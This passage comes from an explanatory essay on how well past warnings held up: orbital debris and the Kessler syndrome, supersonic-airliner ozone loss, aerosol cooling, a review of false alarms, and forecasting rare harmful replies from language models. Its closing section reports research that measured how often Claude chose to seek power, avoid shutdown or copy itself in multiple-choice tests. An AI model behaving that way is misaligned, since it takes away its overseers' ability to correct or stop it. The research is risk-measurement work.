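Kessler compares a predicted growth of 510 objects a year with an actual average of about 300, close to the lowest rate that the 1978 paper considered. Growth was slower than predicted partly because of the response to the paper's warning. That warning, and the discovery that just 19 explosions of American upper-stage rockets had produced 42 per cent of the catalogued objects, persuaded NASA to fund debris research from 1979. Changes to rocket design and operation in the early 1980s prevented many more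 explosions. High solar activity also swelled the upper atmosphere, which dragged more debris down, and Soviet launches declined. China, however, added more than 2,000 catalogued fragments when it destroyed one of its satellites in a 2007 weapons test.

The 1978 model predicted two collisions by 2009, both catastrophic, if the number of objects grew by 320 a year. Kessler, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in a second paper called *The Kessler Syndrome*, list four accidental collisions, of which only the last was catastrophic.

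| Date | Objects | Altitude | Catalogued fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1991 | Cosmos 1934 and debris from Cosmos 926 | 980 km | 2 |
| July 1996 | Cerise satellite and a rocket fragment | 685 km | 1 |
| January 2005 | American rocket stage and a rocket fragment | 885 km | 4 |
| February 2009 | Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 | 790 km | over 1,500 |

A working Iridium satellite and a dead Russian one collided at 11.6 kilometres a second. This was the first clear example of the kind of collision Kessler and Cour-Palais had predicted.

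The collision area used in 1978 was too small, but the two retrospectives give different estimates of the error. Kessler cites later studies that put the area at 2.5 times the original value, while Kessler and colleagues find that an increase of about 50% would fit the observed collisions. The first correction would raise the expected number of collisions from two to five, and the second would raise it to three. The four observed collisions are too few to show which correction is right.

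The model also treated every collision as catastrophic. Tests have since shown that a break-up takes about 40 joules of impact energy per gram of target. At 10 kilometres a second, the projectile must weigh at least 1/1,250 as much as the target, and it must hit something solid. The fragment that struck the Cerise satellite only cut off a boom. In a later NASA model, 45 per cent of collisions are catastrophic, which is consistent with the short record of actual collisions.

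Kessler and Cour-Palais predicted close to the amount of small debris that NASA measured after 1990, but they expected it to come from collisions. Most of it came from other sources, including flecks of paint, exhaust from solid-fuel rockets and coolant leaking from nuclear reactors in orbit. Their model overestimated the debris from collisions and omitted these sources, and the two errors roughly cancelled, as in Mitchell's temperature projection. The match is weak evidence that the model can predict future debris, because the omitted sources grow in proportion to the number of objects, while collisions grow with its square.

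Break-ups other than collisions still produce most debris, according to the European Space Agency's annual survey (ESA, 2026). Accidental break-ups of all kinds have averaged nearly ten a year over the past two decades, but only about 1.5 a year matter much once the lifetime of the fragments is taken into account.

### A cascade that takes decades

John Gabbard, who kept an unofficial record of satellite break-ups at the US military's tracking centre, coined the name "Kessler Syndrome" soon after the 1978 paper appeared. Its meaning changed as it spread through journalism and science fiction. Kessler and colleagues describe an episode of the Japanese television series *Planetes* in which one collision leads to billions of fragments "in a very short time" and cuts the Earth off from space.

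Kessler writes that he never meant a cascade lasting days or months. The 1978 paper also did not claim that the number of objects had already passed a critical threshold. Kessler and colleagues expected that collisions at 2010 densities would take decades to significantly change the amount of small debris, but that a rapid, badly planned expansion in low orbits could greatly speed this up.

### When drag cannot keep up

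Drag from the upper atmosphere slows fragments until they fall and burn up. This takes months or years at low altitudes, but the air thins so quickly with height that large fragments between 920 and 1,020 kilometres take a few hundred years just to sink to about 800 kilometres. The amount of debris keeps growing if collisions create fragments faster than drag removes them, and the number of objects at which this begins is called the critical density.

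In a 1985 weapons test, the US Air Force destroyed an 850-kilogram satellite at an altitude of 525 kilometres, high enough for radar to catalogue most of the large fragments and low enough for observers to watch nearly all of them fall. From the data, Kessler and Anz-Meador (2001), in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, concluded that such a break-up produces about 90 fragments heavy enough to destroy another satellite of the same size.

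The result works like the reproduction number in the first section. If each of the 90 fragments has a 1 in 180 chance of hitting an intact satellite or rocket stage before it falls, one break-up causes half a break-up on average, so R = 0.5. At a chance of 1 in 90, R = 1. Since that chance is proportional to the number of intact objects in the region, so is R. Setting the production of fragments equal to their removal gives

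fragments per intact object = (σᵢ/σ_f) × R/(1 − R)

where σᵢ is the collision area of two intact objects and σ_f that of an intact object and a fragment. Kessler and Anz-Meador used 53 and 14 square metres. With R = 0.5 the fragments settle at 3.8 for each intact object, and with R = 0.9 at 34. When R reaches 1 there is no level at which they settle.

There were then about 0.5 dangerous fragments for each intact object, which corresponds to an R of about 0.12 in the formula. Below this value, the number of fragments would fall. Between 0.12 and 1, the population is unstable, meaning that fragments increase even if nobody adds another intact object, but eventually level off. Above 1, the population is runaway, meaning that fragments would increase without limit if operators kept replacing the satellites they lost, though in practice operators would eventually stop.

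Using the February 1999 catalogue, Kessler and Anz-Meador found that the population of orbiting objects was unstable between 600 and 1,000 kilometres and in runaway between 800 and 970. The runaway finding was less certain because nobody had data on how a rocket stage breaks up in a collision. If rocket stages produced no dangerous fragments, no altitude below 1,020 kilometres would be in runaway. Growth would also be slow, with the number of dangerous fragments between 900 and 1,000 kilometres taking about a century to double.

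The thresholds are numbers of intact objects, so an explosion or a weapons test does not set off a runaway. It adds fragments sooner, but the number of intact objects determines the eventual total. Removing fragments while leaving old satellites and rocket stages in orbit would therefore not solve the problem.

Lewis and Kessler (2025) updated the calculation with fragments from later collisions and tests. The thresholds barely changed, but the number of intact objects below 1,020 kilometres had risen from about 1,000 to over 12,000, largely because companies had launched constellations, which are large groups of satellites that work as one system. Lewis and Kessler found a runaway population at nearly all altitudes from 520 to 1,000 kilometres.

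### Constellations that can steer

The 2025 result leaves out collision avoidance, although most new satellites can manoeuvre. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) concedes that this omission probably made the result too pessimistic, and adds manoeuvres to the model. He estimates how many satellites each planned or existing constellation could maintain if its orbit were otherwise empty. He assumes that every manoeuvre succeeds, cutting a working satellite's collision rate to 1 per cent of what it would otherwise be. He also assumes that satellites last five years and that 1 per cent of them fail.

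In the basic calculation, seven of the 14 constellations exceeded a critical size. Two exceeded the threshold for a runaway population and five the threshold for an unstable one. Lewis then changed some assumptions about the satellites and added two constellations with less complete plans, which raised the count to nine of 16, with six above the runaway threshold. The table gives some of the results.

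| Constellation | Planned satellites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX data centres) | 1,000,000 | runaway |
| E-Space | 453,963 | runaway if the satellites cannot steer |
| Starlink Generation 3 | 100,000 | unstable |
| Starcloud | 87,996 | runaway if the satellites are as large as Starlink's |
| Starlink mobile service | 15,000 | below both thresholds |
| Guowang | 12,992 | runaway |
| Eutelsat Next | 528 | unstable |

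The number of satellites alone is a poor predictor of whether a constellation exceeds a threshold. Eutelsat Next exceeds one with 528 satellites, while Starlink's mobile service stays below both thresholds with 15,000 larger ones. Altitude matters a great deal because drag removes very few objects from higher orbits. Lewis calculates a runaway threshold of less than one satellite at 1,800 kilometres for Blue Origin's Project Sunrise, which plans to put at least 300 in each orbital plane.

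E-Space's constellation passes the test if its 10-kilogram satellites can manoeuvre. Without propulsion, fewer than a hundred of them could remain at its highest planned altitude before collisions caused runaway growth in the number of objects.

Failed satellites cannot steer away from collisions, so they can add substantial risk even when working satellites steer very well. Suppose an operator keeps 10,000 working satellites in an orbit with almost no drag and replaces them every five years. If steering cuts each working satellite's collision risk to 1 per cent of what it would otherwise be, the working fleet has the same total risk as 100 satellites that cannot steer. If 1 per cent of each generation fails, 100 dead satellites are added every five years. After fifty years there are 1,000 dead satellites, with ten times the total collision risk of the working fleet.

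According to Lewis, regulators usually miss this because they assess the risk from a single satellite and count its risk of hitting a large object as zero while it can manoeuvre. A limit on each satellite's risk does not limit the total number of collisions. For example, ESA's standard for its own missions allows a satellite at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of colliding with anything larger than a centimetre between the end of its mission and re-entry. A million satellites at that limit would have about a thousand such collisions, and their replacements would have another thousand.

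Lewis's test favors constellations by leaving out all other satellites and debris, ignoring fragments below the model's minimum mass, and assuming better avoidance than operators achieve. But some results depend on guesses about unbuilt satellites. Telesat's constellation, for instance, moves from unstable to safe if its satellites last eight years instead of five. The test also gives no timescale, so a constellation that fails it might do little damage for decades.

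Avoidance may also get worse just when operators need it most. Gopalan and Honnappa (2026), in *Averting 'Gravity'*, assume that each satellite can handle only so many close approaches at once. In their model,

chance that avoidance fails = a + (1 − a) × q/(q + Q)

where a is the failure rate with no fragments around, q is the number of fragments, and Q measures the capacity to deal with them. If a is 5 per cent, the failure rate rises to 52.5 per cent when q equals Q. The orbit can then settle into either a low-debris or a high-debris state at the same launch rate. In one example with a at 5 per cent, operators who had passed the tipping point would have to cut launches by 26 per cent to get back to the low-debris state.

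Better steering raises the launch rate at which the orbit tips, but it also makes the resulting fall worse. With *a* at 0.5 per cent, the required cut is 39 per cent. The number of fragments stays low for a while after launches pass the sustainable rate. These results come from a deliberately simple model with illustrative settings, so they don't establish a safe launch rate for any real orbit, but they give a reason not to treat a low fragment count as proof that the current rate is safe.

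### The CRASH Clock

*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) measures how much safety in orbit now depends on continuous manoeuvring. Its CRASH Clock is the average time until two tracked objects would pass close enough that they might collide if all manoeuvres stopped. The threshold is 10 metres for two satellites or a satellite and a rocket stage, and 5 metres for a satellite and a piece of debris.

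The main Starlink shell, about 550 kilometres up and 30 kilometres thick, has roughly 2 satellites in every 10 million cubic kilometres, or about 3,600 in all. Counting any approach within 10 metres as a possible collision gives a collision area of about 300 square metres. At 10 kilometres a second, the gas formula given earlier yields 0.09 possible collisions a day, or one every 11 days, in that shell alone.

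Across all low orbits, the expected time to a possible collision if satellites stopped steering fell from 164 days at the start of 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days by 4 May 2026. Under the square law, about 48 per cent more satellites in the same orbits would be enough to produce the last drop. Between the last two dates, the chance of at least one possible collision during a day without steering rose from 17 to 33 per cent.

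The clock does not predict when a collision will happen, because operators steer satellites to avoid collisions. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025, about one every 1.8 minutes. The clock also does not measure how close the population of objects in orbit is to runaway growth. Its values depend heavily on the chosen distances. Using 4.8 metres between satellites instead of 10 gave 701 days for 2018 and 23 for 2025, although the fall was again about thirtyfold.

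Satellites are unlikely to lose steering completely, but a partial loss has already happened. During a solar storm in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days to hold their altitude, and the unpredictable drag made it very hard to tell which were at risk of colliding. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Operators could continue to use the orbit after such a collision, but at greater risk.

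### Two centuries of simulated collisions

Every year ESA simulates how debris in low Earth orbit will change over the next 200 years. For the 2026 report, it started from the objects in orbit on 1 January 2025 and ran each scenario 100 times. In one scenario nobody launches anything again, and debris still increases because the objects already there keep colliding. In the other, launches, explosions and disposal continue much as they do now, and the collision rate rises exponentially.

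ESA also estimates total risk by combining the chance that each object will break up with the harm its fragments would do to working satellites. If present behaviour continues, the projected total is four times what ESA treats as the limit for long-term sustainability. ESA acknowledges that this limit is a choice. It assumes the launch traffic of 2014 and successful disposal of 90 per cent of objects within 25 years of the end of their missions. ESA's *Sounding the alarm* (2025) notes that the risk projected from actual behaviour in 2014 was already three times the limit.

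Spent rocket stages account for 65 per cent of the present risk, dead satellites for 30 per cent and constellations for only 3 per cent. This doesn't contradict Lewis, whose calculation concerns maintaining much larger constellations indefinitely, but it means that removing a few old rocket stages could reduce the risk a great deal. In 2010 Kessler and colleagues reported a simulation in which removing five well-chosen objects a year kept the catalogue from growing, if operators also disposed of 90 per cent of new objects. According to Gopalan and Honnappa, nobody had removed any debris by 2026.

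### Satellites that burn up

Disposing of satellites may cause harm of its own. Under international guidelines, operators should bring satellites down within 25 years of the end of their missions, and American rules now require it within five. Much of each satellite burns up on the way down, leaving fine metal particles in the upper atmosphere. ESA counted 1,200 intact satellites and rocket stages that re-entered in 2025. It is not known whether these particles will harm the ozone layer, but they might provide surfaces on which chlorine turns into forms that destroy ozone, as the particles from Mount Pinatubo did.

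If a constellation had a million satellites that each lasted five years, 200,000 would re-enter each year, about 170 times the number of objects that re-entered in 2025. Their total mass would be 115,000 tonnes a year at the 575 kilograms that Lewis assumes for a Starmind satellite, or 600,000 tonnes at SpaceX's figure of 3,000 kilograms. The higher estimate is three-quarters of the 800,000 tonnes of CFCs that industry produced in 1974.

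A tonne of metal particles may not do the same damage as a tonne of CFCs. CFCs last for decades, so their stock was on course to reach 40 to 80 million tonnes. If metal particles stayed up for three years, their stock would be at most 1.8 million tonnes by the stock equation, even with every satellite burning up completely. However, particles act through their surface area, and a tonne of very fine particles has far more surface than a tonne of coarse ones. To estimate the effect on ozone, researchers need to know how large the particles are, how long they stay up and how fast chlorine reacts on them. They can measure all three in laboratories and with aircraft or balloons while re-entries are still in the low thousands.

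## Supersonic airliners and aerosol cooling: warnings that were revised or withdrawn

In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners could destroy a large part of the ozone layer. The same summer two NASA scientists, Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, calculated that dust and haze from human activity could cool the Earth enough to start an ice age. Neither harm occurred. Johnston's chemistry has largely held up, but nobody built the fleet. The cooling forecast had errors in both its inputs and its assumed growth in dust and haze, and Schneider abandoned it within a few years.

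### Exhaust at 20 kilometres

Around 1970 the US government was paying for two prototypes of a supersonic airliner, with a planned fleet of 500 to 800 aircraft. The aircraft would cruise at about 20 kilometres, inside the ozone layer, where exhaust stays for roughly two years. A study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had estimated that the fleet would add 7 to 70 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides to the stratosphere, and concluded that this "may be neglected". Most of the concern was about water vapour, which a scientist at Boeing calculated would reduce ozone by 3.8 per cent.

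In March 1971, at a meeting of a government advisory panel in Boulder, Colorado, two scientists presented a calculation in which nitrogen oxides reduced ozone by only 1.8 per cent. Johnston then proposed a motion that the oxides were potentially important, and the panel voted it down. Johnston (1981) recalls in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* that the two scientists had used one reaction rate that was 10,000 times too high. When he corrected it and added a newly published rate for a reaction involving water, the calculated loss was 49 per cent. The newly published rate later turned out to be badly wrong as well.

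Nitric oxide destroys ozone in a catalytic cycle like that of chlorine. In *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides* (1971), Johnston calculated that 30 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides, well within the range that the study group had dismissed, would roughly halve the ozone. He noted that he might be wrong if the stratosphere converted the oxides to less reactive nitric acid faster than chemists thought, or if the engines were cleaner than expected.

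Nobody could yet calculate how the exhaust would spread, so Johnston assumed six depths for the exhaust layer, from 1 to 16 kilometres above and below the aircraft, and worked out the ozone loss for each. *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991) reports that the losses ranged from 3 to 23 per cent. Johnston settled on a global loss of 13 per cent, give or take 10 percentage points, with up to 50 per cent near the busiest routes.

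A simpler comparison gives a reason for concern without any model of the atmosphere. The fleet would burn 77 billion kilograms of fuel a year, and Johnston assumed 15 grams of nitric oxide per kilogram:

77 × 10⁹ × 15 g ≈ 1.2 million tonnes of nitric oxide a year

That is about as much as natural processes supply to the stratosphere, so the fleet would have roughly doubled the supply of nitrogen oxides, the main natural destroyer of ozone there. But because the added oxides had a lifetime of two years, their stock would have levelled off at about 2.3 million tonnes, and more than 90 per cent of it would have gone within five years of grounding the aircraft. This mistake would have been much easier to undo than the use of CFCs, which last for decades.

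### A forecast that changed sign

Congress funded a research programme on the question, which ran until 1975. One group funded by the programme calculated a global ozone loss of 12 per cent, and the programme recommended engines that emit one-sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore then repeatedly recalculated the effect of a fixed amount of exhaust, about a third more than Johnston had assumed, as understanding of the chemistry improved.

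| Year of calculation | Eventual change in ozone |
|---|---|
| 1972 | −33% |
| 1975 | −10% |
| 1977 to mid-1980 | an increase |
| 1981 | about −5% |
| 1988 | a loss about as large as in the mid-1970s |

The predicted effect could change from ozone loss to ozone gain because nitrogen oxides destroy ozone high up but produce it lower down, through the same reactions with methane and sunlight that make smog. In 1974 Johnston and a co-worker put the altitude where production gives way to destruction at about 13 kilometres. New measurements of the reactions that control hydroxyl then seemed to raise it above 20 kilometres, which meant the exhaust would produce more ozone than it destroyed. In 1978 Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues at NASA found that 100 aircraft would increase ozone by 0.03 to 0.12 per cent, and they saw no cause for concern about fleets of a realistic size.

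In 1980 laboratories found that hydroxyl reacts with nitric acid and two other compounds much faster than earlier results had indicated. The new rates lowered the calculated amount of hydroxyl. The crossover, the altitude above which aircraft exhaust destroys more ozone than it produces, returned to 12 to 14 kilometres, and models again predicted that the aircraft would deplete ozone. The earlier overestimate of hydroxyl had also exaggerated the damage from CFCs, so someone who relied on the Livermore model in 1979 would have thought the aircraft harmless and CFCs much more damaging than they appeared two years later.

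The models of 1979 predicted far more nitric acid in the lower stratosphere than balloons and aircraft had measured there, a sign that the models might be wrong. This test used the existing atmosphere, so it didn't require a fleet of supersonic airliners.

Predicted ozone loss depended on the engines and the cruising height as much as on the chemistry. In a later Livermore model, engines that emitted 40, 15 or 5 grams of nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel reduced ozone by 19, 9 or 3 per cent respectively. At 15 grams, exhaust released between 18 and 21 kilometres caused a loss of 7.6 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent when it was released three kilometres lower. A modest change in how the model mixed the air cut that smaller loss to 0.01 per cent. Johnston wrote in the 1991 review that no model was good enough to use in deciding where between 14 and 19 kilometres it might be safe to fly.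 According to the IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, most of the ozone loss predicted for the cleanest engines comes from water vapour, the pollutant people worried about in 1970.

### What can be scored

Other sources of nitrogen oxides can be used to test whether the airliners' exhaust would destroy ozone. In August 1972 a burst of protons from the sun produced a large amount of nitrogen oxides over the Arctic, and a satellite recorded a clear fall in ozone between 35 and 50 kilometres. A 1980 calculation reproduced the fall fairly well. The nuclear explosions of 1961 and 1962 provided a test closer to cruising height, because they injected nitrogen oxides into the lower stratosphere. Modellers calculated that ozone should have fallen by up to 4 per cent in 1963, but the long ozone record from Arosa in Switzerland varies too much to confirm or exclude a loss of that size.

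The forecast for the whole fleet can't be scored. Concorde was the only one of three supersonic projects still in service in the 1990s, with 13 aircraft. Even if each had done as much damage as one of the planned 500, Johnston's central estimate would imply a loss of

13% × 13/500 ≈ 0.3%

which is far too small to detect.

The fleet did not grow as the warning had assumed. Congress refused further money for the prototypes in the spring of 1971, after a debate mainly about cost, national priorities and sonic booms. Johnston's report is dated June, so his warning did not stop the fleet. By the definition in the first section it was a false alarm, since the harm would not have occurred even without a response. But his claim about what 500 such aircraft would do may well have been right. The research programme also produced an unplanned but useful finding in 1973, that chlorine destroys ozone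 in a similar cycle. Molina and Rowland used this finding in their work on CFCs.

### Dust and an ice age

Aerosols are fine particles suspended in the air. Rasool and Schneider, in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols* (1971), calculated how much more sunlight the Earth would reflect if there were more of them. If a layer of particles reflects a fraction r of the sunlight and lets a fraction t through, and the ground below reflects a fraction a, then

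total reflected = r + t²a/(1 − ra)

The second term is light that passes down through the layer, reflects off the ground and escapes, sometimes after several reflections. If the ground reflects 10 per cent of the light that reaches it, adding a layer that reflects 5 per cent, absorbs 5 per cent and transmits the rest raises the total reflected from 10 to about 13 per cent, so less sunlight is left to warm the Earth. Over snow that reflects 80 per cent, the same layer lowers the total to about 73 per cent. Rasool and Schneider noted that some industrial particles might cause local warming over such surfaces.

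Rasool and Schneider put all the added particles in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, where the air is nearly as warm as the ground, so the particles trapped very little heat, unlike a greenhouse gas. They assumed the particles' present opacity was 0.1 and found that a fourfold increase could cool the surface by up to 3.5 °C. They wrote that this cooling might be enough to trigger an ice age if it lasted several years. Doubling carbon dioxide warmed their model by only 0.8 °C.

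Rasool and Schneider's estimate of the warming from carbon dioxide was less than a third of what Manabe and Wetherald had published four years earlier. They acknowledged this in a note, attributing the difference partly to lower values for the gas's absorption and partly to the way their model spread the warming through the air. They cared more about how the warming changed as carbon dioxide increased than about its size, but its size determines whether it exceeds the cooling from aerosols. Their model started from 300 parts per million, and the 2024 level of 424 is half a doubling above that, which gives 0.4 °C of eventual warming with their figure and 1.5 °C with the IPCC's best estimate.

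The evidence that particles were increasing was also weak. One source was a record from Mount Wilson in California, where the air let through 9 per cent less light than 50 years before. A loss of 9 per cent adds about 0.09 to the opacity, which would roughly double a background of 0.1. But Mount Wilson overlooks Los Angeles, so the record may mostly reflect the growth of that city's smog.

The assumption about growth was even bolder. A fourfold rise in 50 years requires growth of 2.8 per cent a year, compared with 1.2 per cent for the doubling in 60 years that Rasool and Schneider thought possible for the recent past. They based the fourfold rise on a projection that humanity's "potential to pollute" would increase six- to eightfold. Particles stay in the lower atmosphere for only about a week, so they hardly accumulate, and emissions would have had to rise about fourfold and stay there.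 Instead, many industrial countries reduced smoke and sulphur, mostly because of concerns about health and acid rain. Rasool and Schneider had allowed for a similar reduction, closing with the remark that nuclear power might largely have replaced fossil fuels by the end of the 50 years.

The model also fixed cloud cover at half the sky, so it left out any response by clouds. *Aerosols*, a history published by the American Institute of Physics, describes the effect of particles on clouds as one of the main disputes of the time, and theory and data as too weak to show whether pollution would cool or warm the Earth.

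Schneider soon reworked the calculation. He concluded that he had applied particle levels typical of polluted regions to the whole world, and that much of the background haze was natural and would not grow with industry. He also decided that his figure for carbon dioxide's warming effect was about three times too low. The light-scattering calculations, which the climatologist James Hansen had done for the 1971 paper, were not at fault, and particles do cool the Earth on balance. In a 1975 review of other people's models, Schneider put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 3 °C. The same year, the geochemist Wallace Broecker argued in *Climatic change* (1975) that, if man-made dust was unimportant, the cooling since 1940 would give way to pronounced warming within a decade or so. Hansen's group reported that by 1980 the world was 0.2 °C warmer than in the mid-1960s.

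### Four false alarms out of 88

Neither warning is among the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner examined for the European Environment Agency. To find cases, they searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few books by critics of regulation supplied most of the list. They then compared each case with reviews by international bodies or, where there were none, by national agencies or in journals. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

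| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | mobile phones |
| Alarm that no government acted on | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and a disease of maize called southern corn leaf blight.

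Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the criteria count many uncertain risks as real although nobody has demonstrated harm. He says, for example, that the study treats deliberately cautious upper limits as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. If he is right, some of the 28 "real risks" may be false alarms.

The objection has merit because the two verdicts required different standards of proof. Only false alarms had to meet the "high confidence" test, and cases on which experts disagreed usually failed it. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the international agency that classifies carcinogens had found only one substance "probably not carcinogenic". They also admit that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might reach a different number. But the critics' list was poor too, since it included global warming and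 ozone depletion.

The share of false alarms also depends heavily on which cases one leaves out. Four of all 88 cases were false alarms, or 4.5 per cent, but the share rises to 12.5 per cent among the 32 cases firmly judged real or false. If all 11 alarms that governments ignored were also false, which is unlikely, the share would be 15 of 43, or 35 per cent.

Two of the four warnings failed at different steps. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. Officials noted that large epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested another in about 1977, and that every new strain had caused one. The government vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. These patterns came from a handful of past events and did not measure how easily this virus spread between people. The saccharin warning failed at the mechanism. The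 sweetener does cause bladder cancer in rats, but apparently by a process that does not matter in humans.

### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers use to cure meat, can form carcinogens called nitrosamines in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, so American regulators didn't ban them. Instead, in 1978 they lowered the permitted amount in bacon and required manufacturers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after inspections began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines. Critics later called the episode one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". But a lack of harm after manufacturers changed the recipe is weak evidence about the effects of the old one.

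Showing that a warning prevented harm requires evidence that the response reduced the cause and that the cause produces the harm. For bacon, it is well established that the response reduced the cause, but Hansen and Tickner do not estimate how many cancers this avoided. For CFCs, the flights over Antarctica and the later levelling-off of the restricted gases are good evidence of both, although the comparison with a world without the treaty still depends on a model.

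The cooling forecast fails this test even though pollution fell in many countries, because governments were responding to other harms and the calculation had overstated the danger.

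## Rare AI behaviours that appear only with very many uses

Developers typically test a language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt, on hundreds or thousands of prompts before releasing it. After release, users may send it billions a day. This is an example of the first section's case of a rare event with very many trials. By the rule of three, even thousands of tests without a harmful reply cannot rule out a great many harmful replies at that volume. Researchers now try to forecast such replies by measuring how close a model comes to producing them in tests. These forecasts are useful as long as later prompts resemble the tested ones.

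### Rare conditions among 800 million users

Some conditions among users are too rare for a small sample to show reliably. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, so a tester who drew 1,000 messages at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding none.

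These figures describe users' condition, not harm caused by the model. A person may have been planning suicide long before opening ChatGPT, and the reply may help, make no difference or make things worse. The counts are also uncertain, because OpenAI has to accept some false positives to catch most of the relevant conversations. Suppose 0.05 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches four-fifths of them but wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 0.07 per cent of users, and more than two-fifths of those flags would be wrong.

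Estimating the harm would require knowing how often the model replies badly in these conversations and what happens to the users afterwards. OpenAI reported that an update had reduced bad replies in ordinary traffic by 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the topic, but did not give the rate before or after. It also reported that the new model failed in 9 per cent of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9 per cent rate cannot be applied to the 1.2 million people to estimate the number of bad outcomes a week.

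### A probability for every prompt

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. It measures how likely the behaviour is even if every reply in the test was harmless.

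Much of the danger usually lies in the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will tend to include more dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues therefore define Q(n) as the level that one prompt in n reaches:

chance that a random prompt has p ≥ Q(n) = 1/n

The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability, p, near Q(100,000). Testing 1,000 prompts gives a rough value for Q(1,000), but estimating Q for much larger numbers of prompts requires extrapolation.

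For this they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values from very different distributions approach one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel form, after converting each probability into a score:

s = −log(−log p)

If the assumption holds, the fraction of prompts that score above s follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale once s is high enough:

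log(fraction above s) = a × s + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the fraction to 1/n then gives the score that one prompt in n should reach, and converting that score back gives Q(n). The theory does not guarantee the Gumbel form, and the researchers justify choosing it partly by analogy with how language models improve with longer training.

### A small example

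Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts and finds that the tenth highest elicitation probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the highest is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). These are rough estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000). On the straight line, each tenfold increase in prompts divides the exponent by the same factor, here 6/4 = 1.5.

| One prompt in | Exponent (without the minus sign) | Elicitation probability |
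|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

With one reply per prompt, the tester would almost certainly see no harm, but the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce a harmful reply about once in 60 tries. The conversion to scores matters here because the probability rose a hundredfold between the first two rows, and repeating that step would give 100 per cent at 100,000 prompts and an impossible 10,000 per cent at a million.

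The chance that at least one of the 100,000 prompts draws a harmful reply is higher than 1.7 per cent, because the less dangerous prompts add to it. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In the example it comes to about 10 per cent.

The forecast is sensitive to chance. If the highest of the 1,000 probabilities had been one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would be 0.3 per cent instead of 1.7 per cent. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

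### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, first tested requests for dangerous information. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 chemical and biological topics, then used 100 to 1,000 of those prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models. To save computation, in most experiments they measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer.

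Across all settings, 72 per cent of the forecasts of the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86 per cent. The average error was nevertheless 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Since the forecasts within a factor of ten were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were small in absolute terms.

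A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The second set of experiments tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and measured how likely Claude was to pick the bad option in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no system prompt in the test had raised that probability above 50 per cent, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model's answers to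 multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

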